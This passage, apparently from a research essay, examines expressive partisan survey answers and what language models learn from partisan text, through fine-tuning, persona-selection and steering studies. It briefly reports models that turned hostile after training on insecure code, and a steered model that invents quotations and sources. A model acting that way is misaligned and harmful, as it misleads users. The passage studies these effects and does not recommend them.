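Y is the respondent's answer. R is 1 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats, and T is 1 for people given a treatment meant to reduce expressive responding, such as payment. ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. Among untreated people, the average Democrat's answer is β₀ and the average Republican's is β₀ + β₁, so β₁ is the ordinary party gap. Among treated people, the gap is β₁ + β₃. If the treatment moves both parties' answers equally, the shift appears in β₂ and the gap stays the same. A negative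 β₃ means the treatment narrowed the gap.

On average, the party gap was about 19% of the scale without treatment and 14% with it, a reduction of roughly a quarter. The estimated change was −0.047 (standard error 0.007), so the average reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance. Results varied more across individual studies, where 39 of 48 estimates showed a smaller gap and 20 of the 48 were statistically significant.

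The gap can shrink by a quarter even if far fewer than a quarter of partisans change their answers. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 19 points falls to 14 if one person in forty in each party switches away from the partisan answer. Even the full gap is modest compared with what the parties share. Republicans usually gave high answers to the questions where Democrats did. Across the 242 questions, the parties' average answers had a correlation of 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it, although researchers had mostly picked the questions because they expected partisan bias.

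Paying respondents for correct answers cut the gap by about 6 points, or one third. Asking them to be honest and using unasked questions each cut it by about 2 points, and only one of the five articles using unasked questions gave consistent evidence of expressive responding. List experiments found no evidence of it, either in the pooled data or in any single study.

Payment may remove more expressive responding than an honesty request because it is stronger, but it also has more ways of changing answers for irrelevant reasons. Three experiments randomly assigned some people to payment and others to an honesty request, but they don't settle the question, because payment did no better in two of them and much better in the third. Evidence of expressive responding also varied by topic. It was especially strong for economic conditions, guns and immigration, and weakest for COVID-19, party stereotypes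 and dating preferences. Because 29 of the 44 studies covered a single topic and few used more than one technique, an apparent difference between techniques may come from the topics instead.

The estimate of a quarter could therefore be too low if weak treatments left some expressive responding in place. It could also be too high for any one topic that researchers chose because they expected to find expressive responding there. The estimate also combines cheerleading with congenial inference. The crowd photographs and the Florida records show that cheerleading exists, but not how much of the average reduction it accounts for.

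### Why strong partisans are a problem for both accounts

If party loyalty causes expressive responding, more loyal people should do more of it. Strong partisans should enjoy cheering more and be more prone to reason toward conclusions that suit their party. Treatments should then have their largest effect on strong partisans.

Graham found little sign of this. Treatment reduced the gap by 3.2 points among people who only lean toward a party and by 4.9 points among strong partisans, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Strong partisans also start further apart, and treatment closed 21% of their original gap, compared with 27% for weak partisans. Graham's other measure scores each answer by how well it suits the respondent's own party, and on it the three groups were almost identical.

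The results by education gave no better support. To cheer or to make a congenial inference, Marta has to know that high unemployment is bad news for a president, and educated people generally know better which facts help which side. Skill at reasoning should also make it easier to argue oneself into a convenient conclusion. The reductions should therefore have been larger among more educated people, but they were, if anything, slightly larger among people with less education.

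Some individual studies suggested that expressive responding is more common among educated or politically knowledgeable people. Malka and Adelman note that in the inauguration study, the gap between Clinton and Trump voters in choosing the wrong crowd was 25 points among people with a college education and 9 points among those without one. Prior and colleagues found that politically knowledgeable people made the most party-serving errors and responded most to payment. These patterns don't hold as a general rule across the 44 pooled studies, though they may be real for particular questions.

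Bullock and colleagues' model could reconcile the two accounts. If strong partisans place a very high value on cheering (a high c), a small reward won't outweigh it, and they will keep cheering despite the payment. Researchers would then underestimate expressive responding among the people who do it most. This predicts that larger rewards should work better, especially on strong partisans. Graham finds no convincing evidence of a larger effect from larger rewards in either of the two experiments that varied reward size. Both experiments used small sums, so the explanation isn't ruled out, but it currently has little support.

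The other possibility is that much of what these treatments remove is only weakly connected to identity. Some respondents may answer quickly with the first party stereotype that comes to mind, and take more care when they are paid. Weak partisans can answer this way as readily as strong ones. Their answers would still be more partisan than their perceptions, but would hardly count as signals.

### Is the rest of the gap sincere?

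Prior and colleagues thought their findings were bad news for survey research but "good news for democracy", because partisans who hide inconvenient facts from an interviewer can still use them when they vote. Malka and Adelman dispute both claims. They argue that there is little evidence of widespread insincerity on the issues that most divide the parties, and that insincere partisans will probably vote with their party anyway.

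One objection to the evidence is that many questions in the original experiments concerned details few people argue about, such as how much the government spends on servicing its debt, and the partisan gaps were only 9% to 15% of the scale. Peterson and Iyengar later asked about more heated disputes, such as whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. Most of those gaps were between 30 and 50 points, and paying for correct answers reduced them by about a third. They also asked five questions about COVID-19, where the largest gap was 50 points, and paying 25 cents or a dollar per correct answer did not reduce the gaps.

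Hunt Allcott and colleagues looked at behavior as well as survey answers. In April 2020 they asked people to predict the number of COVID-19 cases that month. Democrats predicted more than Republicans, and paying for accuracy did not narrow the gap. Mobile phone location data also showed that people in Republican-voting counties were keeping less distance from one another, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences between places. These data describe counties rather than survey respondents, so they don't show that each respondent acted on their own prediction, but they are what we would expect if the beliefs were real. In the same study, payment did sharply reduce the gap in predictions of Trump's approval rating for handling the pandemic. Evidently the same people can answer some questions sincerely and others expressively.

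Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, found that nearly everyone who endorsed the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election appeared to believe it, though only about half of these believers were confident. They tested sincerity with two versions of an honesty request, a list experiment, two chances to express related feelings, and two bets on predictions that had stemmed from the claim. If the claim is a loyalty test among Republicans, most of those who pass seem to do so by believing it, as Funkhouser's theory would predict. But trust in the politicians and media who repeated the claim would also produce sincere believers, and these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

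Malka and Adelman also argue that when circumstances discourage one convenient belief, insincere partisans switch to another that serves the same purpose. Martin Bisgaard found that partisans who accepted unwelcome economic news changed their minds about whether the president was responsible for it. Khanna and Sood found that people who read an unwelcome table correctly then questioned the credibility of the research behind it. In Bullock and colleagues' data, unpaid factual answers also correlated more strongly with vote choice than paid ones did. Malka and Adelman infer that ordinary, unpaid answers are the better guide to political behavior, and that surveys that pay for accuracy measure something less relevant to politics.

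Graham replies that an answer can predict behavior without being a good measure of belief, and that people who act as if they believe a claim shouldn't count as believers if they don't believe it. This reply seems right for the distinction between identity-signaling and world-model beliefs. Marta will vote against the president whether she thinks unemployment is rising or falling, so her vote, unlike her wage decisions, can't show which she believes. Malka and Adelman's argument shows that a paid answer has limited political consequences, but not whether the unpaid one was sincere.

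The two sides disagree less about the numbers than their conclusions suggest. Malka and Adelman accept that some measured bias is insincere, and Graham's average leaves three quarters of the gap in place. That average doesn't show whether the remaining gap reflects sincere belief or expressive responding that persists despite small payments.

### Two experiments on the economy after 2024

Democrats and Republicans rapidly swapped their views of the economy when Trump returned to office after the 2024 election. This gave researchers an unusually good opportunity to study how much of what partisans tell surveys is expressive, but two experiments from that period led to very different conclusions.

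In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked Americans to forecast inflation over the next year, first in September 2024 and again in March 2025. Everyone received $2 immediately. Some were also promised a fixed $4 a year later, while others were promised up to $10 then, depending on how accurate their forecast was. The table shows the forecasts in percent, after Rholes and Wabitsch capped the most extreme ones.

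| | Democrats, unpaid for accuracy | Democrats, paid for accuracy | Republicans, unpaid for accuracy | Republicans, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, mean | 2.14 | 0.16 | 7.26 | 2.37 |
| September 2024, median | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| March 2025, mean | 14.90 | 6.32 | −1.59 | −0.55 |
| March 2025, median | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Rholes and Wabitsch's main result is that payment reduced the partisan gap by about 70%. They measured the gap as how far Democrats' forecasts would have to move, on average, to match the whole distribution of Republicans' forecasts. It fell by 75% before the election and by 66% after it. The difference between the parties' mean forecasts fell by a little under 60% both times. After the election, the medians were only 3.2 points apart without payment and 2 points apart with it.

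The difference between means and medians shows that a minority with very high or very low forecasts produced much of the original gap. Payment made such forecasts rarer. Among Democrats in March 2025, the range covering the middle half of answers shrank from 12 points to 3. Some of that change may reflect less cheerleading, but a person who types "40" without much thought will also take more care when money depends on it. Carelessness can't explain everything, because payment had its largest effect on Republicans while a Democrat was president and on Democrats once Trump was in office, and carelessness shouldn't shift from one party to the other when the presidency does.

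Rholes and Wabitsch call most of the disagreement cheap talk, meaning that people reported forecasts they didn't hold because they lost no money by doing so. They reason that payment should eliminate cheap talk but not bias in how people process information. But if payment makes people reason more evenly, it also reduces that bias, and they themselves suggest that motivated reasoning responds partly to incentives. Their results are strong evidence that unpaid inflation forecasts are more partisan than paid ones, but much weaker evidence that unpaid respondents reported forecasts they didn't hold.

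Graham's experiment ran in April and May 2025 and used the same online survey platform. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that more than 2,800 people predicted official figures for economic growth, unemployment and inflation that the government had not yet released. Some could earn $2 for a correct prediction. Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more positive about the economy than Democrats without that offer and 0.38 more positive with it, but the reduction was not statistically significant. When Graham instead sorted predictions by whether people expected conditions to improve, stay the same or worsen, the offer did not change the gap at all.

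Payment made people spend longer on the questions and made them more likely to look things up, but they reached equally partisan conclusions. Graham had also asked them to write down their thoughts before predicting. If payment had led them to consider both sides, their written thoughts should have shown it, but payment made little difference to what they wrote. Graham told Dolan that the gap therefore "appears to be mostly genuine", though the study can't exclude a small expressive component.

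The two experiments conflict less directly than their conclusions do. Both paid respondents for predictions, so neither result comes from people looking up the answer. But an open-ended inflation forecast can take almost any value, and a few extreme answers can greatly widen the gap between the parties. Graham combined three statistics and measured the gap in standard deviations, which gives such answers less influence. Graham's respondents were also least consistent over time on inflation. The size and timing of the rewards differed between the experiments as well. The difference in measurement looks like the best explanation, and researchers could test it by asking the same people both sets of questions.

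*Economic Evaluations and Partisan Faultfinding*, which uses daily Gallup survey data, finds that partisanship influences answers to economic questions most when they are about society as a whole and less when they are about personal finances. That fits Marta, who told the interviewer that unemployment was rising but would probably describe her own hiring difficulties accurately.

### From survey answers to public posts

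Language models learn far more from forum posts, articles and comments than from survey responses. We can't assume that a quarter of the partisan difference in this public text is expressive, as it is in surveys, because the speakers and the audience are different.

A survey respondent talks to a stranger who will never learn how they vote at the next election. List experiments hide each person's answer even from that stranger and find no change, which suggests that fear of the interviewer doesn't make survey answers partisan. But they don't test whether fear of one's friends does, and Marta's forum includes people whose opinion matters to her and who can reply. When Elizabeth Connors asked partisans to answer questions about fraud in the 2020 election in a way that would impress members of their own party, they gave the party's view, and when asked to disappoint those members, they gave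 the opposite. People evidently know which claims will please their side, although this doesn't show how often they act on that knowledge.

An experiment by Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews suggests that it also matters whether a person's answer has consequences. All participants could earn money for correct answers to political questions. Some were paid if their own answer was right, while others voted in a group and were paid if the majority was right. The party gap was about 5 points when people decided alone and 13 when they voted. A forum post is more like the vote than the individual decision, because nothing Marta writes about unemployment will affect her income.

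Both findings suggest that public posts are more expressive than survey answers. The estimate could be too high or too low, depending on who chooses to post. Surveys are designed to represent everyone equally, whereas a few people write most of what appears in a political thread. When Graham and Huber offered survey respondents five extra questions, 64% accepted overall, and nearly 80% did when they expected questions about partisan disputes and rumors. The most partisan and politically engaged people were the most eager. Malka and Adelman point out that people may enjoy answering such questions and still be sincere.

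Suppose 40 members of a party endorse a false claim in a survey. Of these, 30 believe it and 10 are cheerleaders, who endorse it only to show support for their party. If the cheerleaders post about the claim five times as often as the believers, they will write about 63% of the posts. If the believers post five times as often as the cheerleaders, the cheerleaders' share falls to 6%. The survey results would be the same in both cases, and the wording of the posts might be too.

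The experiments also matter for researchers who use surveys to judge simulated respondents, because the people surveyed usually had no reward for accuracy. A simulation that exactly reproduces the gap between the parties' answers also reproduces the expressive part of that gap.

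## What training on partisan text teaches a model

A model in training gets posts without the people behind them. Believers and cheerleaders can write the same sentence, and the model learns only to predict which words come next. When several kinds of people could have written a text, good prediction takes the form of a mixture:

P(answer | context) = Σ P(group | context) × P(answer | group),

where the sum runs over the groups that the writer might belong to. P(group | context) is the probability of each group given the text so far, and P(answer | group) is how often members of that group give the answer.

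Suppose a text reads "Unemployment this year is". Supporters of Marta's party continue with "rising" 30% of the time, supporters of the president's party 5% and news reporters 2%. After a dry opening, the writer is probably a reporter (80%), with a 10% chance of each kind of partisan, and averaging the three rates with these weights gives "rising" a probability of about 5%. After three angry sentences about the president, the chances might be 90% for Marta's party and 5% for each of the others, and the probability of "rising" rises to 27%. The increase comes entirely from the changed estimate of who is writing, since what the model has learned about unemployment is the same in both cases.

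The formula is a simplification, because real text depends on more than the writer's group. For example, a partisan who has just quoted the official rate is less likely to write "rising" than one who hasn't. A network also doesn't need to hold an explicit list of groups. Andreas's toy network was trained on unlabeled documents by three types of author, and it behaved much as the formula predicts.

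Marks and colleagues apply the same idea to fine-tuning. In their persona selection model, pre-training teaches a distribution over personas, and each later training example counts as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. This shifts weight toward the personas that would probably have given the trained reply. Suppose the weight is initially split evenly between an economist, who gives the official unemployment rate 98% of the time, and a partisan, who gives it 70% of the time. One training example containing the official rate raises the economist's share to 58%, and ten independent examples raise it to 97%. The partisan keeps the other 3%, and a user's angry opening could restore some of the lost weight, because the conversation also counts as evidence.

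Some odd results fit this account well. After researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, it also claimed that the United States has 38 states, as a 19th-century writer might. In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers trained models to write insecure code and found them hostile in unrelated conversations. Persona selection explains the hostility as a result of the fact that people who plant security holes are often malicious. A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the theory could have explained a friendly model just as easily. Someone defending the theory pointed out that the training examples looked deliberate, and the commenter conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. The objection still matters for partisan text, because predicting what a model will learn requires estimating,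 before training, how common each kind of writer is.

### The same 30% from believers and cheerleaders

Suppose that 30% of a group's posts about jobs assert that unemployment is rising, and that the claim is false. If a model recognizes the group and gives the claim probability q, its average prediction loss on that choice is

L(q) = −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q).

The loss is lowest where 0.3/q equals 0.7/(1 − q), which is at q = 0.30. This is true whether everyone who posts the claim believes it or half of those posts are partisan cheerleading, because the loss has no term for what the posters meant. In the second case, only 15% of the group's posts express a belief that unemployment is rising. But in both cases, a model that gave the claim a probability of 0.15 would have a loss of 0.68 instead of 0.61, and training would push the probability back up to 0.30.

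That result covers only the sentence that makes the claim. Training also scores the model on what the writers say next, which can differ between the two worlds. Suppose that in some threads another user offers the poster a $50 bet on the next official figure, and that believers accept 60% of the time and cheerleaders 10%. Posters who make the claim would then accept 60% of these bets in the world of believers and 35% in the mixed world. To predict those threads well, a model has to learn which of the two rates holds in its training text.

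The next question is how much text of this kind a corpus holds. Bets are the clearest case, though people also turn them down because they dislike gambling. Purchases and business decisions would reveal more, but Marta would probably write about her wage increase under another name on a forum for warehouse managers. If that post and her partisan one enter the corpus as separate documents, the model has no way to connect them. Memoirs and court records occasionally make private talk public, but mostly that of politicians and broadcasters, who may not talk at home the way ordinary posters do.

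Corrections are easier to find, because they sit in the same thread as the claim. The correction itself mainly supplies the true figure. Evidence of the poster's sincerity comes from what they do next, such as disputing the figure, dropping the subject or admitting they were joking. But few people post corrections. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French-language study of Facebook comments on fake news, found that only 7.1% of 294,988 commenters had ever tried to stop a false story, and more than four fifths of those had done so only once. These are shares of commenters, so one frequent corrector could still have reached many threads.

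A model might also learn about cheerleading from people who write about it. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the researchers had never shown it an example of Pangolin doing so. Similarly, articles on expressive responding could teach a model that partisans don't always mean what they tell pollsters. To use this when continuing Marta's story, the model would have to apply a general statement about partisans to her, which takes more inference than switching languages.

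### Who writes the posts

P(answer | group) is a share of posts, so a person who posts a hundred times counts a hundred times. Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* (2019) matched a survey of 2,427 American adults to the 1.1 million tweets they had published over a year. Just 10% of users wrote 97% of the tweets that mentioned national politics. People who strongly disapproved of President Trump wrote 72% of these tweets, people who strongly approved wrote 25%, and the 30% of users with milder views wrote the remaining 3%. Users who tweeted about politics also felt colder toward the other party. Among Republicans on the site, 51% of those who tweeted about politics gave Democrats a very cold rating, compared with about a third of those who didn't.

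When a model learns from such text what "Republicans" or "Democrats" write, its examples come from a minority with unusually strong feelings. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) found the same pattern in national election surveys. On both Facebook and Twitter (now X), the people who rated the two parties furthest apart posted about politics most. On Twitter, Democratic voters led in posting by about 45 percentage points in 2020, but by 2024 Republican voters had a modest lead. These estimates rely on people's own reports of how often they posted, but a swing that large would change what a model infers from the fact that a text is a tweet. Which party the model gave more weight to would depend on whether its developers had collected the tweets in 2020 or 2024.

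*Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of comments on news articles, found that the most active 1% of commenters posted hateful comments more often than the next 9%, though most of the differences it measured between active and inactive users were small.

Heavy posters may still be sincere. Someone who detests the other party has more reason to cheer against it and more reason to believe bad news about it. In pooled survey experiments, Graham found little sign that strong partisans answer more expressively than weak ones, so we can't use the concentration of posting to tell which of the two 30% worlds a corpus comes from.

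Partisan posters also supply only part of the political text a model reads. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found that news pages produced 43.7% of political posts, and that over 80% of political content came from sources that weren't explicitly political. Partisan text is even more diluted in training corpora. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified an average of 5.4% of documents in pre-training collections as politically engaged, and 2.46% of documents used in later training. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about three to one. A model asked a neutrally worded question about unemployment can therefore draw on a great deal of text by people with no partisan loyalty.

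### Training on one side's words

Researchers can rarely afford to pre-train a large model several times on different mixtures of text, so they take a finished model and train it further on text from one party. This drastically changes P(group | context), the probability the model assigns to each group having written the text, because one party wrote all the new training text.

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, on 4.76 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. To select committed partisans, they counted people as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones, and as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones. Each copy then completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" a thousand times, for 30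 public figures and social groups. A separate program scored the completions as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers used the average scores to predict which party's supporters had rated each figure or group more warmly in a national survey.

The best version was right 97.33% of the time, or about 29 times out of 30, but simply averaging the tone of the real tweets that mentioned each name got 28 out of 30. Between 65% and 70% of the tweets that the copies generated were word-for-word repeats of tweets in the training data. The experiment shows that a model can reliably reproduce a community's attitudes, but it gives little evidence about whether the model did more than memorize what the community had written.

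Even a model trained on tweets from only one party learned a spread of answers, and the stereotypical answer was far from certain. After "Dr. Fauci is a", for example, the Republican copy's most likely next word was "liar", at 2.96%, but "hero" came third, at 2.13%. The Democratic copy gave "hero" a probability of 10.36%.

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on each of six bodies of text: left, center and right, each from news outlets and from Reddit. They scored the results on the political compass test, whose 62 statements place a respondent on an economic and a social scale, both running from −10 to 10. The largest shift took RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa moved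 by an average of 1.60 points on that scale after Reddit text and 0.64 after news. Extra data and more passes over it didn't push the model to the extremes.

The political compass measures opinions. Feng and colleagues tested something closer to Marta's sentence, judgments about factual claims, when they trained four partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation, using items rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The left-leaning versions were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and missed more of it from left-leaning ones, and the right-leaning versions did the reverse. For example, the right-leaning versions labeled as true an item in which Donald Trump said that crime was reaching record levels. The left-leaning versions labeled as true an item in which Bernie Sanders said that people in Flint were paying three times as much for poisoned water as he paid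 for clean water in Vermont.

The right-leaning versions had not necessarily learned that crime was at a record high. A detector classifies a whole passage, and it can respond to the passage's style and source as well as its content. A model trained on a lot of right-leaning news may treat that style as normal. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask the same models about the crime rate in neutral words, and Feng and colleagues didn't ask their detectors that question.

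Hostility toward the other side is easier to trace to the training text. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had models complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are", and classified the completions by tone. For the models they later trained on partisan tweets, the odds of a negative sentence were 82% higher after "They are" than after "We are" before that training, and 550% higher afterward. The odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher after "We are" before the training and 361% higher afterward. A typical completion from the Republican version of GPT-2 was "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America."

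To test the suspected cause, Hu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 seven times, once on all the tweets and six times after removing half or all of the sentences that praised "us", attacked "them" or both. When they removed all the sentences of both kinds, the bias fell to about the original model's level or below. Removing only one kind lowered it less. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison because it links the hostility to particular sentences, not just to training on Twitter. It also fits the 30% example, since changing how often something appears in a group's text changes how often a model trained on that text produces it.

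All three studies used models that were tiny by current standards, and what they measured was mostly warmth, opinion or tone.

### Sports loyalties without the politics

If models learn which traits go together in people, then teaching a model one trait of a group should also teach it others. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested this with Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model much larger than GPT-2. Terry trained one copy to answer "What's your favorite sports team?" with teams from the American South (99 in all) and another to answer with teams from coastal states (98 in all). Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, and chose nine political questions in advance, each answered on a scale from 0 to 9.

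Both copies' answers shifted away from the original model's in much the same way. Their answers were more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one. Both copies sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, while the original almost always gave 9. When Terry asked for explanations, the copies often contradicted themselves or produced nonsense, such as "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection" as a reason for supporting abortion.

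This shared shift suggests that the training made the model less stable, or taught it to state preferences it used to decline to give. Terry considers both possibilities. Training a third copy on a neutral preference, such as favorite foods, would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

This result counts against a crude version of persona selection, in which any sign of group membership leads the model to adopt the group's politics, but it counts less against a more careful version. Suppose, hypothetically, that 55% of fans of Southern teams and 45% of fans of coastal teams are conservative. Even a model certain it was playing a Southern fan should then give conservative answers only slightly more often than a coastal fan would, and nine questions could easily miss the difference. The training data also didn't resemble the answers of a real fan, since no one names 99 different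 favorites in response to the same question, so the model may not have inferred any particular kind of speaker from it.

Terry's experiment does show that a loose association with a region doesn't necessarily lead a model to produce partisan speech. The models in Jiang's and Hu's experiments reproduced political content that was in their training text, whereas Terry's model would have had to infer the politics from its data.

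### When reactions bring a belief with them

Partisan posts are often first-person reactions, such as a groan at a headline or a jeer at the president. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what a model learns from nonpolitical reactions. They started from the theory behind cognitive behavioral therapy, in which a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate thoughts as well as what they notice, how they explain events and how they cope.

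Wu and colleagues had another model write short reactions to everyday events, like a late bus, from each of six core beliefs (that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and their opposites). It wrote about 343 reactions for each belief, using the same situations and questions, and the reactions almost never named the belief. The researchers trained ten models on one belief at a time, then gave them a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item described a situation and offered six replies, one for each belief. They counted the reply with the highest average probability per word or word piece as the model's choice.

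The important items covered matters left out of the training: statements about the self, rules for living, coping, attention and explanations. On these, the share of choices that matched the trained belief rose from 16.7% (chance) to between 31% and 41% across the ten models, an increase of 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points. Training on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events didn't produce this increase. In the model that Wu and colleagues examined most closely, choices still shifted by 15 points on the items whose wording gave the fewest clues.

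Training on a few hundred reactions also changed how models behaved on other tasks. On factual questions, versions trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable chose "I don't know" more often than their "capable" counterparts, though they did about as well when that option wasn't available. Even on questions both versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" one chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often.

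The most useful comparison for partisan text is between ways of presenting the same sentences. Wu and colleagues trained three of the models on the reactions, presented either as the model's own replies or as the reported thoughts of someone called Sam. The shifts on the untrained items, in percentage points, were as follows.

| | Model's own replies | Sam's thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 | 16.5 |
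| Qwen3-8B | 19.2 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 18.9 | 15.4 |

The effect was larger when the model was trained to express the thoughts in its own voice, but attributing them to Sam still produced about three quarters of the effect or more. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgments about Sam somewhat more than their judgments about themselves, but their judgments about Jordan, who never appeared in the training data, changed in much the same way.

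This is hard to reconcile with the mixture formula, under which text about what Sam thinks should raise P(answer | Sam) and leave other people's answers unchanged. A likely reason for the leak is that every training example expressed the same belief, so the model could predict all of them without tracking who was speaking. Pre-training is different because the corpus contains text from both parties, and a model that confuses them has higher prediction loss. If that explanation is right, a model trained further on one party's posts should repeat their content when writing in other voices more readily than a model trained on both parties' posts together. The second kind of model may therefore not leak as much as Wu's did.

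Training on a partisan's reactions might therefore teach a model more than their wording, including habits of blaming the president for bad news and overlooking good news. The result is harder to extend to a claim like "unemployment is rising", because pre-training has usually given the model plenty of text with the real unemployment rate, whereas no official statistic records whether a model is incapable. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the trained beliefs survived contrary evidence. They also didn't mix sincere and insincere reactions, since each set came from a single belief by design. A cheerleader's post looks like a believer's, so a model that learned from it the way these models did would presumably pick up the attitudes that usually go with such a post, including ones the cheerleader doesn't have.

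Their own checks also give a reason to be careful with the word "belief", which they use only for a pattern of responses. When they subtracted how likely each reply was after a neutral prompt that described no situation, only 6.1 points of Llama-3.1-8B's shift remained, and that remainder no longer set the trained belief apart from the others. Much of the effect was therefore a general increase in the likelihood of certain kinds of replies, whereas someone who feels incapable would be expected to react more strongly to a failed exam than to no event at all.

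### Turning up the party inside a model

The studies discussed so far compare models before and after training. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) instead examined what a model had already learned from ordinary training. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model whose parameters are public. At each of the model's 32 layers, Tam trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones.

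At layer 18 the classifier reached an AUC of 0.945, meaning that, given one random tweet from each party, it would rank the Republican one as more Republican 94.5% of the time. On tweets it hadn't trained on, its AUC was 0.935. When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4% of the time. The gap is partly because the two measures aren't comparable and some tweets contain no clue to party, like Senator Rand Paul's annual "Happy Festivus". Still, the activations evidently contain more information about party than the model's direct answers do.

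We can't tell from a high AUC alone what the classifier has learned. Tam broke the activations into thousands of narrower features, and several of the most important ones resembled talking points. One responded to Republican complaints about tax collection, immigration enforcement and censorship, and another to Democratic language about voting rights. A classifier can do fairly well using such topics alone, since the parties in Congress choose different topics to tweet about.

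Tam then used the classifier's direction to steer the model as it completed 150 unfinished sentences on disputed issues. At layer 18, Tam added a push toward the Republican or the Democratic side, equal to 15% to 30% of the activations' overall size. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with universal coverage and a fairer system when pushed left, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. On a $15 minimum wage, the model pushed left cited an Economic Policy Institute study to say that 41 million workers would earn more. Pushed right, it cited a Cato Institute study to say that the policy would cost each family $1,200.

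The model also invented quotations. In the "nightmare" completion, it quoted Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, on tax increases of 20% to 30%. In other completions, it made up statements by Anthony Fauci and Barack Obama. Tam found that the model got their general politics right, but could trace none of the specific statements to them. This is an unusually clear example of group-linked speech, because the model had learned which people and institutions argue for which side well enough to invent new statements for them.

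Some of the published examples don't follow the pattern. For "Repealing Obamacare would", pushes in both directions produced arguments against repeal. For "Packing the Supreme Court would be", the left push produced a completion in which Obama calls the idea a "grave threat", and the right push produced an argument that a law creating 13 seats would be constitutional, which is roughly the opposite of what the parties say. Tam describes the changes as systematic but gives only examples and doesn't report how many of the 150 completions moved in the expected direction.

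Tam also didn't test any control directions. A push of that size might disturb the text in any direction, so researchers usually compare it with an equally large push in a random direction or along an unrelated contrast, such as formal versus informal writing. Tam instead tried some less political questions. The push changed answers about the American Dream and the best places to live, with the model suggesting Portland and Seattle when pushed left and Omaha and Tulsa when pushed right. It barely affected advice on buying a car or heating a home. This makes general damage less likely, but it doesn't show whether an equally large push in another direction would have changed the same answers.

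The gap matters most for the invented quotations. When Tam removed the partisan component, the model still made up a newspaper byline for the legal commentator Jonathan Turley. A small model finishing a sentence that sounds like news may invent sources regardless of any change to its activations. The partisan push probably did affect which camp the sources came from, but a comparison with a random push would show how much of the inventing depended on the partisan push. Wu and colleagues ran a better comparison of this sort in Llama-3.1-8B, looking only at choices with the same positive or negative slant as the trained belief. Removing the part of the training specific to that belief lowered its share of these choices from 51.1% to 44.8%, while removing the corresponding part for another belief with the same slant left it at 49.9%.

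In the mixture formula, moving along Tam's direction is somewhat like changing P(group | context). The apparent speaker changes, and the claims change too, including numerical ones. This doesn't show whether the model would use the $1,200 figure for anything else. It also doesn't show that the model adjusts to its users, as Tam suggests it does, because the tweets came from politicians and the prompts contained no user.

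### Changing the side but not the sincerity

Jiang, Feng and Hu changed which side's text a model learned from, and Tam changed which side an already trained model leaned toward. Their results are strong evidence that models learn who tends to say what and can reproduce it in detail. None of these experiments varied whether the writers meant what they wrote, so they can't show whether a model learns to tell sincere statements from insincere ones.

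An experiment could do that with two sets of invented posts. In both, 30% of a fictional party's posts would claim that unemployment is rising. In one set, the people who make the claim would also hold back on hiring, turn down risky job offers and bet on a higher rate. In the other, half of them would do the opposite, like Marta. Models trained on the two sets should repeat the claim equally often, but they may differ in how they continue a new story about a party member who has just posted the claim and now has to set wages. If the member cuts wages equally often in both cases, the models treat the post as a sincere belief whether or not people in the training data acted on it.

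A third set would contain the posts but nothing about anyone's actions, which is probably closest to what most partisan text offers. To guess whether the writers believed their posts, the model would have to rely on what it had learned about people in general, most of whom believe most of what they say. That would be sensible for an ordinary claim but would give the wrong answer for Marta, and the prediction loss on her post would be the same as if the answer were right.

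## How simulated partisans compare with real ones

Nobody seems to have trained models on sets of posts like those, but researchers often ask existing models to answer surveys as if they supported a particular party. Comparing the models' answers with real people's shows how much a model has learned about what partisans say, and sometimes gives some evidence of whether it has learned why they say it.

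### Running and scoring a simulated survey

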